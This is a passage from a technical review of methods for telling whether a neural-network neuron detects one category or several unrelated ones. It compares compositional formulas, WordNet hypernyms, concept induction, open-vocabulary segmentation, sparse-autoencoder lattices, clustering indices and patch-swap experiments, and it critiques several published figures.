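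The IoU does not help with the difficult cases. For 37 of the first 40 neurons, one can compare Mu and Andreas's verdicts with the scores of the three-term formulas. The mean IoU is about 0.10 for the 15 categories with related words, and about 0.07 for both the nine categories with unrelated words and the 13 polysemantic neurons. These averages are not in the paper, and the groups are small, but the results suggest that formulas fit better when the vocabulary has words for what the neuron detects, and that otherwise they fit about as poorly as they do for a polysemantic neuron.

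Mu and Andreas are more cautious about the behaviour that their formulas fail to explain, which they suggest could come from noise in the activations, errors in the neuron's responses or concepts absent from Broden. Any of these could also explain an odd term in a formula, including the terms that led them to call a neuron polysemantic.

### The count over all activation ranges

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand, but they used formulas for five ranges of activation instead of one formula for the strongest activations. They counted a neuron as free of polysemanticity only if all the labels from all five ranges were related. About 15 per cent of the neurons met this condition. They warn that the evaluation is subjective and that the numbers are only indicative.

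The two figures measure different things. Mu and Andreas's 31 per cent describes neurons when they are most active. A neuron that responds strongly to windmills and faintly to closets could pass their inspection but would fail the later one, which also requires the weaker responses to fit. The formulas also differ in length, with up to ten terms in the earlier study and three for each range in the later one.

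Stricter conditions alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose each of the five ranges independently has the same 69 per cent chance of a meaningful formula that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. The chance that all five are meaningful is then 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16 per cent, almost exactly what La Rosa and colleagues found. The close match is partly luck, because the ranges of a single neuron are not independent and the labels also have to be related from one range to the next. But the calculation shows that 85 per cent need not mean that neurons are much more mixed than the earlier study suggested.

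It is also unclear how La Rosa and colleagues treated default labels, because their description of the count does not mention the issue. In the lowest range, 93 per cent of the ResNet-18 neurons had a default label. If such a label counted as unrelated to the others, at most about 7 per cent of neurons could have passed, but more than twice as many did. So in many cases the inspectors must have ignored default labels or accepted them as compatible with the rest.

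A similar problem arises when a neuron responds strongly to an object and weakly to its surroundings. If a neuron responds strongly to windmills and weakly to the sky around them, the two labels are related because they occur together, but they do not belong to one category as knives and forks do. The share of neurons counted as polysemantic will depend on whether the inspector accepts co-occurrence as a relation.

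Which figure is more useful depends on how much the network relies on weak activations. When La Rosa and colleagues masked one range of activations at a time, the network changed its prediction in about 10 per cent of cases for the lowest range and in 12 to 14 per cent for each of the others. Masking only the strongest activations, as Mu and Andreas define them, changed the prediction in 13 per cent. The network evidently also uses activations that the 31 per cent figure does not cover.

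### What each reading predicts

One can test whether the concepts are related by asking what else should be true if they are, rather than by judging whether they look related. For "water OR river OR blue", the neuron might detect open water under the category reading, or both water and the colour blue under the polysemantic reading. Each reading has other possible versions. For example, the category could be smooth, reflective surfaces, in which case the neuron should also respond to polished floors.

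Some observations fit both readings. A network may use blue as one clue among several to recognize water, so a water detector could have a connection from an earlier neuron that detects blue. A water detector could also respond to several groups of images, such as mountain rivers and swimming pools. For the polysemantic reading to hold, blue must be enough to activate the neuron strongly in a group of images without water.

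How later layers use the neuron's output could provide another clue. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a network with neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The rest of the network can use the context to distinguish the two features, so sharing a neuron need not cause errors. If a neuron represents both water and blue, later layers should likewise combine its output with other information to distinguish them, at least where the difference affects the answer. The table lists the predictions of these versions of the two readings.

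| Evidence | Category reading: open water | Polysemantic reading: water, and blue anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| A single replacement concept | "Open water" fits the neuron's activity at least as well as the three-term formula | "Open water" misses the blue objects, and "blue" misses the brown rivers |
| Response to unlisted members | Active on grey seas and green lakes, but not on blue walls | Active on blue walls and shirts in scenes without water |
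| Clusters of active inputs | There may be several groups, such as rivers and pools, but all of them contain water | At least one group consists of blue things without water |
| Upstream circuits | Ripples, reflections and blue add up as evidence for water, and blue alone has little effect | Blue alone is enough to activate the neuron, and so is water of another colour |
| Downstream use | The activation supports the same conclusions whichever kind of water caused it | Later layers use other neurons to tell water from blue where the difference matters |

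## Looking for one concept that replaces the disjunction

If a neuron detects one category, a single concept should describe it at least as well as the list of disjuncts does. A researcher can test this by proposing a concept that covers the disjuncts, such as "open water" for "water OR river OR blue", and then checking it on inputs the formula does not cover. The search picked the disjuncts to fit the neuron, so any concept that covers them will seem to fit if it is checked only on the inputs they cover.

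The annotation vocabulary will usually lack the concept, so candidates have to come from elsewhere. Researchers have taken them from a dictionary of word meanings, from Wikipedia's categories, and from segmentation models that can locate whatever a person names.

### Broader terms from WordNet

WordNet is a database of English words that links each term to broader ones, called hypernyms. "Cat", for example, leads to "feline", "carnivore" and "animal". Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used these links to add concepts to Broden that nobody had labelled. They matched each object label to its WordNet entry and gave every broader term a mask that combines the masks of the terms below it, so a pixel labelled "cat" or "dog" also counts as "animal". This raised the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177.

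More than half of the concepts that matched AlexNet's neurons by IoU were broader terms, although such terms make up only 43 per cent of the enlarged vocabulary. This count probably overstates how often a neuron detects a broad category. In the paper's example, "cat" is the only labelled member of "feline", so the two have the same mask and the same score. No measurement on that dataset could show whether a neuron responds to felines in general or only to cats.

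A broader term is itself a disjunction, since "animal" has the same mask as a formula that joins every labelled animal with OR. WordNet fixes the members of a broader term in advance, while the search picks whichever labels raise the IoU. The broader term therefore has to include members that the formula left out, and its IoU falls if the neuron is inactive on them.

This can separate the two readings. In the earlier example with invented numbers, "water OR river" covers 400 active and 4,100 inactive pixels, and "blue" adds 2,000 pixels, 200 of them active. Suppose half of these blue pixels show sea, lakes and swimming pools, and the other half show walls and shirts. "Open water" then covers the water and river pixels plus the blue pixels that show sea, lakes and swimming pools.

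| Where the 200 active blue pixels lie | IoU of "water OR river OR blue" | IoU of "open water" |
|---|---|---|
| All on sea, lakes and pools | 600 / 6,900 = 0.087 | 600 / 5,900 = 0.102 |
| 100 on sea, lakes and pools, 100 on walls and shirts | 600 / 6,900 = 0.087 | 500 / 6,000 = 0.083 |

The formula scores the same in both cases, but "open water" beats it only in the first. The two scores are close in the second case, so it helps to look at the walls and shirts directly. The neuron is active on none of their area in the first case and on 10 per cent of it in the second, more than the 7.5 per cent for "water" itself.

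Massidda and Bacciu also score each concept by the fraction of its area where the neuron is active. They argue that IoU can miss a concept that a polysemantic neuron responds to reliably if the concept accounts for little of the neuron's activity. The tiny label "canal" from the earlier example would get a perfect score on the area measure, because the neuron is active on all five of its pixels.

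This measure can also help test whether a neuron detects a whole category, a use the paper does not discuss. If the members of a category do not overlap, the category's score is the average of their scores, weighted by area. A neuron that detects animals in general should have similar scores for most kinds of animal. If dogs alone account for a high animal score, the dataset may just contain a lot of dogs.

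WordNet groups things by kind, but neurons often respond to other properties. Cradles, buses and fire escapes probably have no common hypernym narrower than "artefact", and "has vertical rails" is not a hypernym of "cradle" at any level. Massidda and Bacciu also did not include colours among their concepts, so the method as they applied it could not have handled "blue". Failing to find a hypernym is therefore weak evidence that the disjuncts are unrelated.

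### Classes that separate active images from inactive ones

A larger collection of classes may contain categories that WordNet lacks. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, used a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers, and examined a layer of 64 neurons. They could not compare regions of an image, because each neuron in this layer has one activation for the whole image, so they used only the list of objects in each image.

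For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20 per cent. A program then searched the hierarchy for a class that the active images shared and the inactive ones lacked, a technique called concept induction. The object names in ADE20K link the images to the hierarchy, so an image with a labelled door also belongs to the classes above "door". The best result for a neuron was a single class or two classes joined by AND, such as "mountain" and "bushes".

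The program searches for something common to all the active images, which is the kind of concept that could replace a disjunction. It rates each class by its coverage, the share of images that the class sorts correctly into active and inactive. Classes that are too broad score low because they also match inactive images. If 5 images are active and 995 are inactive, "object" would match all 1,000 and have a coverage of only 0.005.

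However, a class that occurs in none of the images would have a coverage of 0.995, because it correctly excludes all the inactive ones. High coverage is therefore weak evidence for a label when active images are rare. Dalal and colleagues report coverage above 0.96 for every neuron that any image activated, including neurons whose labels later failed badly on new images. For this reason, they treated the labels only as hypotheses.

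### Concepts that the researcher names

A researcher who already suspects a category, such as vertical rails, needs to find where it occurs in thousands of images without outlining it by hand. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* uses segmentation models for this. The researcher lists concepts in words, and the model assigns each pixel to the listed concept that fits best. The usual search for formulas then runs on the resulting masks.

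For the strongest activations in ResNet-18, formulas based on such masks fitted slightly better than formulas based on human labels, with a mean IoU of 0.079 compared with 0.070, but the two sets shared only 56 per cent of their labels. Some of the differences were harmless, as when one formula contained "CD player" and the other "video player". Others came from errors, such as tanks that the model labelled as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin checked whether broader terms from WordNet could settle the differences, but this worked for only 4 per cent of the concepts and failed even for "cushion" and "pillow".

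Adding a missing concept to the list of candidate labels can produce a better fit. In ADE20K, the best label for one neuron was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, but the images seemed to show shops and shop windows. When La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts to the list, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose. They changed only the list, so the search would have left out the new concepts if they had fitted worse than the old ones. The neuron may be the same as unit 1 in Mu and Andreas's study, whose vocabulary included shops as scene labels.

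La Rosa and Gilpin also compared explanations of a single neuron, from a network that identifies bird species, at different levels of detail, which they call granularities. The formula consisted of species and birds of certain colours when they used a list of whole birds, and of body parts when they used a list of parts. The combined list gave the highest score, and they conclude that the neuron recognizes both the birds and specific parts of them.

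A shared body part might also explain why several bird species activate the same neuron. If the neuron responds to them because they all have a yellow breast, "yellow breast" would replace the list of species. A disjunction at one level of detail can thus be a single concept at another, and a researcher who looks at only one level may miss that concept.

The method has some pitfalls when testing a category. The model must assign each pixel to exactly one concept on a list, so a pixel labeled "lake" could not also count as "open water". La Rosa and Gilpin recommend separate lists for concepts of different breadth. If a list lacks a suitable concept, the model will use an unsuitable one. With a list that includes "open water" but not "wall", it could label blue walls as water and spoil the comparison that matters. The models also handle patterns poorly, because most of them learned from phrases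 like "a photo of a" followed by an object. A researcher would have to check by eye whether the masks for "vertical rails" mark vertical rails.

### Words that are too broad

Finding a single term that covers all the disjuncts doesn't prove that the neuron responds to one category, because a broad enough term can cover unrelated things. "Artefact" covers cradles, buses and fire escapes, and "thing outdoors" covers rivers and most blue things.

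IoU rules out the broadest concepts. If a neuron is active at 0.5 per cent of locations, its IoU with a concept that covers half the dataset can't exceed 0.01, far below a formula's usual score. But IoU treats all inactive locations alike, whether they show sky or something very similar to what activates the neuron. If a dataset contains few horizontal rails, "rails" and "vertical rails" will have nearly the same score, even if the neuron never responds to horizontal ones.

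La Rosa and Gilpin found in a user study that people are also not good at noticing when a word is too broad. They compared their open-vocabulary method with an older one whose segmentation model can label only a fixed set of classes, which includes "bird" but no species or parts of birds. For the network trained on bird species, the older method put "bird" in every explanation. In the highest range of activations, its explanations covered 67 per cent of the neurons' active locations, but the neurons were active on only 3 per cent of the area the explanations covered. For the open-vocabulary method, the figures were 19 and 13 per cent.

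In the study, 100 participants rated explanations from 1 to 5. When asked how many of the concepts had the right level of detail, they gave the explanations with "bird" an average of 3.22 and the open-vocabulary ones 3.27, although many of the images highlighted only heads or wings. The participants saw only regions where a neuron was active, all of which belonged to birds, and never the parts of birds that left it inactive. They did notice that "bird" was too broad when asked whether the concepts would help to tell species apart, and gave the explanations with "bird" 2.59 and the open-vocabulary ones 4.30.

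One possible remedy is to ban very general terms. When La Rosa and Gilpin compared formulas, they excluded a list of WordNet entries that included "artefact", "structure", "container" and "part". This prevents the worst overgeneralizations, but the cutoff is subjective, and a permitted word can still be too broad for a particular neuron.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much breadth matters. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. As with a neuron, one can ask which inputs activate an entry, and here the inputs were 168,964 tokens given to the language model Gemma-2-2B.

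Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which a larger entry was active on at least 70 per cent of a smaller entry's tokens. They had another language model describe both entries and tested whether the larger one was a true hypernym of the smaller. To pass, the larger entry's description had to fit the smaller entry's tokens, and the smaller entry's description had to exclude the rest of the larger one's tokens. When the larger entry was active on less than 1 per cent of all tokens, 70 per cent of the pairs passed. For example, entries for Reuters and CNN came under one for news media. When the larger entry was active on more than 10 per cent of all tokens, only 3 per cent of the pairs passed.

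A better answer to the objection is to test the word. The neuron should respond to members of the named category that the formula does not list, and stay inactive on things that resemble members but lack the category's defining property. "Artefact" fails because most artefacts leave the neuron inactive. "Vertical rails" passes only if horizontal rails have little effect.

### Checking a label on new images

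Dalal and colleagues did part of such a test. They entered each label into Google Images, collected up to 200 photographs and ran most of them through the network. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its photographs activated the neuron to at least 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum. Twenty labels passed. The table shows a selection, and its last column gives the results for photographs found with the other labels.

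| Label | Coverage on the original images | Active on its own new images | Active on other new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.984 | 100% | 74% |
| Building | 0.997 | 89% | 72% |
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% |
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 89% | 16% |
| River water | 0.995 | 32% | 22% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16% | 39% |

The last two rows show why new inputs are necessary. "Dishcloth and toaster" separated the original images almost perfectly, but photographs of dishcloths and toasters activated the neuron less often than other photographs did. Any single concept proposed for an OR-formula could fail the same way.

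The first two rows show why a neuron's response to members of a category is not enough to support a label. "Building" counts as confirmed because the criterion ignores all other photographs, but the neuron was also active on most of those. Dalal and colleagues ran a further check on held-back photographs and found no significant difference between buildings and the rest. This does not refute the label, because the other photographs came from searches for things like roads and skyscrapers, and many of them must have contained buildings. Non-members are therefore useful only if someone has checked that they don't belong to the category.

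The reported activations also seem inconsistent with the criterion. For the crosswalk neuron, 89 per cent of the photographs reportedly exceeded the threshold of 8.72, but the median activation among the held-back crosswalk photographs was only 4.13. The percentages may instead count any activation above zero. If so, the confirmed labels describe what activates a neuron at all, which is a weaker result than describing what activates it above the threshold.

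Another difficulty is that the score depends on the mix of test inputs. Suppose a description fits 90 per cent of the inputs that activate a neuron and 10 per cent of those that do not. In a test with equal numbers of both, 90 per cent of the inputs that fit the description activate the neuron. If only one input in a hundred activates the neuron, which may be closer to ordinary use, the figure falls to about 8 per cent.

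Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with entries for the first letters of words. They looked for the smallest entry active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens that begin with a given letter. For b, this entry was also active on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". A written description of the entry scored 0.93 on a held-out sample, but its F1, which both false positives and missed tokens lower, was only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. In samples with equal numbers of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" scored better than "begins with the letter", because the samples had too few of the tokens that would have shown "contains the letter" to be too broad.

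The same entries illustrate a category that people had not labelled. If the only categories considered are the 26 first letters, the entry for b seems to detect b and some unrelated tokens. Zhang and colleagues proposed that such entries instead detect a letter near the start of a token, and counted how often they were active on tokens that do not begin with the letter. The entries were active on 25 to 90 per cent of tokens with the letter in second place, depending on the letter, and on 3 to 27 per cent of tokens with it in neither place. The activity on tokens with the letter second supports the proposed category, but the overlap between the ranges and the low F1 suggest that it is only approximately right.

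### Tests for vertical rails and for open water

To test whether the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, a researcher needs images of vertical rails without any of the listed objects, and images of those objects with no vertical rails visible.

| | With vertical rails | Without vertical rails |
|---|---|---|
| Listed objects | Cradles with bars | Cradles with solid sides |
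| Other things | Prison bars, vertical blinds | Horizontal rails, horizontal blinds |

A detector of vertical rails should be active on the left column, and a neuron that responds to the listed objects themselves should be active on the top row. Their responses should therefore differ only on prison bars, blinds and solid cradles.

Horizontal rails test whether the neuron's response depends on direction. If it responds to them as strongly as to vertical ones, it may still detect a single category, but "rails" or "parallel lines" would be a better name. Turning a photograph of prison bars on its side would be a close comparison because little changes except the direction. To check that the neuron isn't just reacting to the photograph being sideways, the researcher could also turn pictures of horizontal rails, which should activate it once the rails are vertical.

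For "water OR river OR blue", the corresponding cases are grey lakes and blue walls. Together, they distinguish more than the two readings.

| Grey lakes | Blue walls | What the neuron probably detects |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | Open water |
| Active | Active | Water and blue separately, or smooth surfaces in general |
| Inactive | Active | Blue |
| Inactive | Inactive | Blue water, or something else common in the original images |

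Only the first row supports "open water". In the second row, if grey walls also activate the neuron, the category may be smooth surfaces. If they do not, the neuron is more likely polysemantic.

Results from real neurons will rarely be this clear. La Rosa and colleagues found that a neuron is often inactive even on images that contain what its formula describes, so we shouldn't expect every grey lake to activate a water detector. A fairer test is whether grey lakes activate it about as often as rivers do, and blue walls no more often than walls of other colours.

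An image generator or editor could help by changing only one thing, for instance by painting a wall blue or replacing the bars of a cradle with a board. The test should measure the neuron's own activation; whether the network's prediction also changes is a separate question. Some of the edited images should keep the listed objects unchanged in every important way. If the neuron doesn't activate on generated cradles with ordinary bars, its failure to activate on generated prison bars is only weak evidence that it doesn't respond to prison bars.

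The test images should also resemble the training images. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested the network trained only on birds with images from ADE20K, one neuron matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, much higher than most scores in this field. They regard such matches as hallucinations, since training had never required the network to recognize a pool table. A neuron's response to an unfamiliar object may come from an accidental resemblance to a bird and be poor evidence of how the network uses that neuron.

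Finally, a researcher can easily adjust a category after seeing the results. If prison bars activate the neuron but blinds do not, "metal bars" will fit both findings. That category may be correct, but the researcher needs another set of images to test it, because the first set suggested it.

### From a description back to a unit

One might also try to confirm a description by starting with the concept and looking for the unit that detects it. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They arranged the entries of their sparse autoencoders in a concept lattice, which orders sets of inputs by inclusion. The lattice includes the set of tokens that activate each entry, as well as the intersections of these sets, which are the tokens that activate two or more entries together.

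They examined 120 pairs of entries that were active together much more often than chance would predict. They gave a language model 30 tokens from each intersection and 30 other tokens, and had it write a rule of at most 20 words for telling the two groups apart. In a separate step, the model used the rule to sort tokens it had not seen. For 37 pairs, or 31 per cent, the F1 was above 0.7. One of these intersections, between an entry for forms of "add" and an entry for verbs of arranging and sorting, consisted of words for adding, inserting and deleting.

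Zhang and colleagues then took all the tokens that a rule accepted, treated them as one concept, and looked for the smallest entry active on at least 70 per cent of them. In 24 of the 37 pairs, this was a third entry, much larger than the intersection that the rule described. The language model compared the meanings in 23 of these cases and judged them unrelated in 12. For example, the rule "farming terms" led to an entry for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Across the 37 pairs, an average of only 19 per cent of the tokens that activated the selected entry belonged to the concept. The entry's typical size was 9,798 tokens, compared with 110 for the intersection.

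This is not evidence that a single concept cannot replace a disjunction. An OR-formula describes one unit by a union of labelled regions, whereas Zhang and colleagues combined two units and kept only the inputs that activate both. This intersection is smaller than either unit's set of inputs, and often no single unit matches it, so the search unsurprisingly ended at a different unit.

The search also favours units that are active on many inputs. A unit active on nearly everything will cover 70 per cent of any concept, and even the most selective unit that does so may be active on many other things. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular neuron detects vertical rails should therefore measure that neuron on rails and on similar things that are not rails. Searching the whole layer for a neuron that responds to most rails could turn up one that responds to straight edges of every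 kind, which would not show whether the original neuron detects rails.

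## Clustering the inputs that activate the neuron

Clustering can begin before the researcher has thought of a category to test, such as vertical rails. The researcher collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and turns each one into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar inputs. An algorithm then groups the vectors into clusters, and the researcher judges whether the clusters are related.

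Several teams have used this procedure to find polysemantic neurons or to measure how polysemantic a neuron is. They differ in what they embed and how they separate clusters, and both choices affect the results.

### Apples, sports grounds and coral

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, studied a late layer with 2,048 channels in the image classifier Inception V3. For each neuron, they took the 100 images with the highest average activation from a set of about 130,000. They embedded each image as the list of its average activations on all 2,048 channels, so two images are close if the whole layer responds to them similarly.

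Their clustering starts with each image in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until the next merge would exceed a distance threshold, usually 15. They then use k-means to sort the images into that number of clusters, and drop outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images. The average embedding of each remaining cluster gives a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activation space that should represent one feature more cleanly than the neuron does.

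Neuron 35 looked polysemantic. Its images showed apples and sports grounds, and three others showed a net-like pattern but formed a cluster too small to keep. Neuron 16 responded to elliptical shapes in many kinds of object, and its images formed a single cluster. So this method can identify a category even if its objects have little in common besides their shape.

Neuron 1 responded to underwater images. At a threshold of 15, the method returned two concepts, one for scenes such as coral and one for scuba divers. At a slightly higher threshold, it returned one. The number of clusters for neurons 1 and 35 depends on the threshold as follows:

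| Threshold | Neuron 1 (coral, divers) | Neuron 35 (apples, sports) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 |

Most people would probably agree with the middle row, which counts coral and divers as one concept and apples and sports as two. But the method gives no reason to choose a threshold of 20 unless someone has already decided which things are related. O'Mahony and colleagues treat the threshold as a way for the user to choose how fine the concepts should be.

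The distance at which two clusters merge also depends on their sizes. The merging rule they used, Ward linkage, merges small clusters sooner than large ones that are equally far apart. In the usual implementation, clusters of 90 and 10 images merge at about 60 per cent of the distance at which two equally separated clusters of 50 would. A second feature that appears in only a few of the top images will therefore seem more closely related to the first than it would if it were common.

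O'Mahony and colleagues also showed eight people images from one concept and asked them to find an intruder from another, sometimes one derived from the same neuron. They were right every time. This supports the claim that each cluster has a coherent theme, but it does not show that different clusters are unrelated, because people can also easily spot an intruder from a related category, such as a fork among knives.

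### What the distances compare

A cutlery neuron's images could easily form separate clusters for knives, forks and spoons, because the embedding also includes other neurons in the layer, which may distinguish them. The choice between the two readings depends on whether the neuron under study treats the utensils differently.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, addresses this by including the neuron's own weights. If h is the vector that arrives at the neuron and w is the vector of its input weights, the neuron embedding is

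e = h ⊙ w,

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Adding up the entries of e is the first step in computing the activation, so each entry shows how much one part of the input contributes. The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus their cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose h has three entries, for ripples, blue and daylight. The neuron's weights are (1, 1, 0), so daylight doesn't affect its activation. A river by day gives h = (3, 0, 4), a blue wall by day gives (0, 3, 4), and a river by night gives (3, 0, −4).

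| Pair | Distance between incoming vectors | Distance between neuron embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| River by day, blue wall by day | 0.36 | 1 |
| River by day, river by night | 1.28 | 0 |

The incoming vectors group the river with the wall because both scenes are in daylight, whereas the neuron embeddings group the two rivers, a grouping that is more relevant to this neuron.

Foote tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model. For each neuron, he used up to 100 texts that activated it to at least 75 per cent of its maximum. He merged clusters that were up to 0.5 apart. Compared with the incoming vectors, neuron embeddings lowered the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73.

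Cleaner clusters do not show whether the neuron detects one category. In the example, a calm blue swimming pool by day could have the same incoming vector as the blue wall. A neuron that detected water by its ripples in rivers and by its colour in pools would then have two clusters, even though both contained water. Foote reports that neurons with several related but distinct behaviours are quite common in GPT-2 small. One neuron had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events.

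For another neuron, a common behaviour outnumbered a rare one by almost 50 to 1. Clustering can reveal rare responses like this, which a person sorting the top examples by hand could easily miss. But each neuron had at most 100 texts, so the evidence for the rare behaviour is probably only about two texts.

Other methods use an embedding from outside the network. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, took 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations and embedded them with a separate sentence encoder. Their method always makes five clusters, so the number of clusters carries no information about the neuron. A language model then describes each cluster, and the method measures polysemanticity by the average similarity of the five descriptions. For one neuron, nearly all the descriptions mentioned units of time, which gave it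 a score close to the monosemantic end.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters descriptions instead of inputs. A language model writes broad hypotheses about the texts that activate a neuron, and another step splits each hypothesis into single conditions. The system embeds the conditions and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups without needing the number of clusters in advance. It then rewrites one description per group several times to make it better predict the neuron's activation.

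Liu and colleagues counted an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Their examples suggest that they counted descriptions more than unrelated features. For one Llama neuron, the three "semantics" were the town name Rolla, towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. An older method had given this neuron a single description, names of US cities, with examples that included Corvallis, Auburn and Pullman. All three are university towns, so the neuron might respond to that category.

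In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) embedded image patches with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The table compares the five methods.

| Method | What it embeds | How it sets the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | Images, by the activations of the neuron's whole layer | Distance threshold, usually 15 |
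| Neuron embeddings | Incoming vectors multiplied by the neuron's weights | Distance threshold of 0.5 |
| PRISM | Text excerpts, by a sentence encoder | Always five clusters |
| Polysemanticity Index | Image patches, by CLIP | Two to five clusters, whichever number separates best |
| NeuronScope | Written conditions for activation | Dense groups of at least two conditions |

Still other methods, including PURE and *DUNE* (2026), cluster inputs by which units in the previous layer contributed to the activation.

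### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar wanted a score that would be high only if a neuron's strongest inputs formed separate clusters, the clusters matched labelled classes, and each cluster had a clear name. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each neuron of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and computed three raw scores:

- **Separability, S.** K-means sorts the patches into two, three, four and five clusters. For each patch, the silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. S is the highest average silhouette among the four sortings, or 0 if none is positive.
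- **Class alignment, Q.** This is the normalized mutual information 2I(y; l) / (H(y) + H(l)). Here y lists the class labels of the images, l lists the patches' clusters, H measures how varied a list is, and I measures how much one list reveals about the other. Q is 1 if clusters and classes match exactly and 0 if they are independent.
- **Distinctness, D.** CLIP compares the average patch of each cluster with 1,602 text prompts, made from 200 class names and 67 general concepts in six wordings. D is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters.

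Each raw score can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compared it with 20 randomized versions, which they call the null distribution. For S they rotated the embeddings at random, and for Q they shuffled the cluster labels. For D they used texts from an unrelated subject or shuffled the link between texts and embeddings. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the randomized scores, the calibrated version of S is

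Ŝ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = (S − μ) / σ,

and the same formula gives Q̂ and D̂. The index is the product

PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂.

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a neuron at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. The maximum is 1.

The randomization for S can't work as described. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves the distances between them unchanged, and the silhouette depends only on those distances. The rotated versions should therefore score the same as the original, apart from small differences between k-means runs, and Ŝ should stay near 0.5. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that Ŝ alone perfectly separates real neurons from the null in the last stage of the network. Their code may have done something different from what the paper describes.

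The full index has a reported AUROC of 0.987 in the last stage and 0.940 in the one before. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null case, so 0.5 would mean no separation. In the last stage, Q̂ alone reached 0.934 and D̂ alone reached 0.874.

These numbers show that the patches are not a random collection, but the patches of a neuron that detects exactly one thing would not be random either. If scoring above the null made a neuron polysemantic, almost every neuron in the last stage would be polysemantic, including the one that Gupta and Kumar present as a dog-face detector. The index has to separate that neuron from polysemantic ones, and the AUROC does not measure whether it does.

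The main example of a high score is channel 1680. About half of its patches show columns and similar vertical structures, and the rest show foliage. The dog-face neuron, channel 1721, scores lower. Its patches form minor clusters by pose, and its distinctness is low.

### A category that spans several classes

The class-alignment component compares clusters with labels, regardless of how the labelled classes are related. To see how this affects a real category, we can calculate Q for a few invented neurons, each with two clusters of 25 patches.

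| What activates the neuron | The two clusters | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Knives and forks | Knives; forks | 1 |
| Dice and poetry books | Dice; poetry books | 1 |
| Four breeds of dog, equally common | Two breeds in each | 0.67 |
| One breed of dog | Facing left; facing right | 0 |
| Grass and brick walls, in the same mix of classes | Grass; brick walls | 0 |

The cutlery neuron gets the same score as the neuron for dice and poetry. Calibration makes no difference, because shuffling the cluster labels destroys the match with the classes equally in both cases. Class alignment therefore counts a category as evidence of polysemanticity if the dataset divides that category into several classes. It can also miss a polysemantic neuron whose two features occur in images of the same classes, as the last row shows.

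The other components do not correct this. Knives and forks can form well-separated clusters, which makes S high. D can also be high, because it only measures how clearly each cluster matches one prompt better than the others. Despite its name, D does not compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both matched "fork" far better than any other prompt would have a high D. As the formula is written, a cluster with an obvious name could also have a low D if its two best prompts were two wordings of the same concept.

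This makes the dog-face example less reassuring. Its clusters followed pose, so they probably matched the classes poorly. If they had followed breed, Q would have been high, because the images came from Tiny-ImageNet, which has separate classes for several breeds. The prompts also included the names of those breeds, which would compete for the best match and lower D. The neuron's low score may be due to these details as much as to its detecting one thing.

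Gupta and Kumar also found higher scores in the last stage of the network than in the stage before it, and concluded that polysemanticity increases with depth. However, neurons in later layers tend to respond to whole objects and their parts, which have names and belong to particular classes, and this alone would raise Q and D. Kopf and colleagues found no consistent trend with depth, though they studied language models and used a different measure.

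### Swapping patches

To test whether the clusters matter to the neuron, Gupta and Kumar edited images for ten neurons with high scores. They took the patch of an image that most activated the neuron and replaced it with one of the following:

- A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's usual range.
- A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron.
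- A patch from the same cluster pasted elsewhere in the image had almost no effect at the original position.

They also changed other regions of the image to check whether the editing itself caused the increase. The increase for patches from the same cluster differed significantly from the result of every control.

The drop for the other cluster is puzzling because its patches are also among the 50 that activate the neuron most, so under either reading they should activate it strongly when pasted in. The surroundings may explain the drop, since foliage in the middle of a colonnade is unusual, or one cluster may activate the neuron more than the other.

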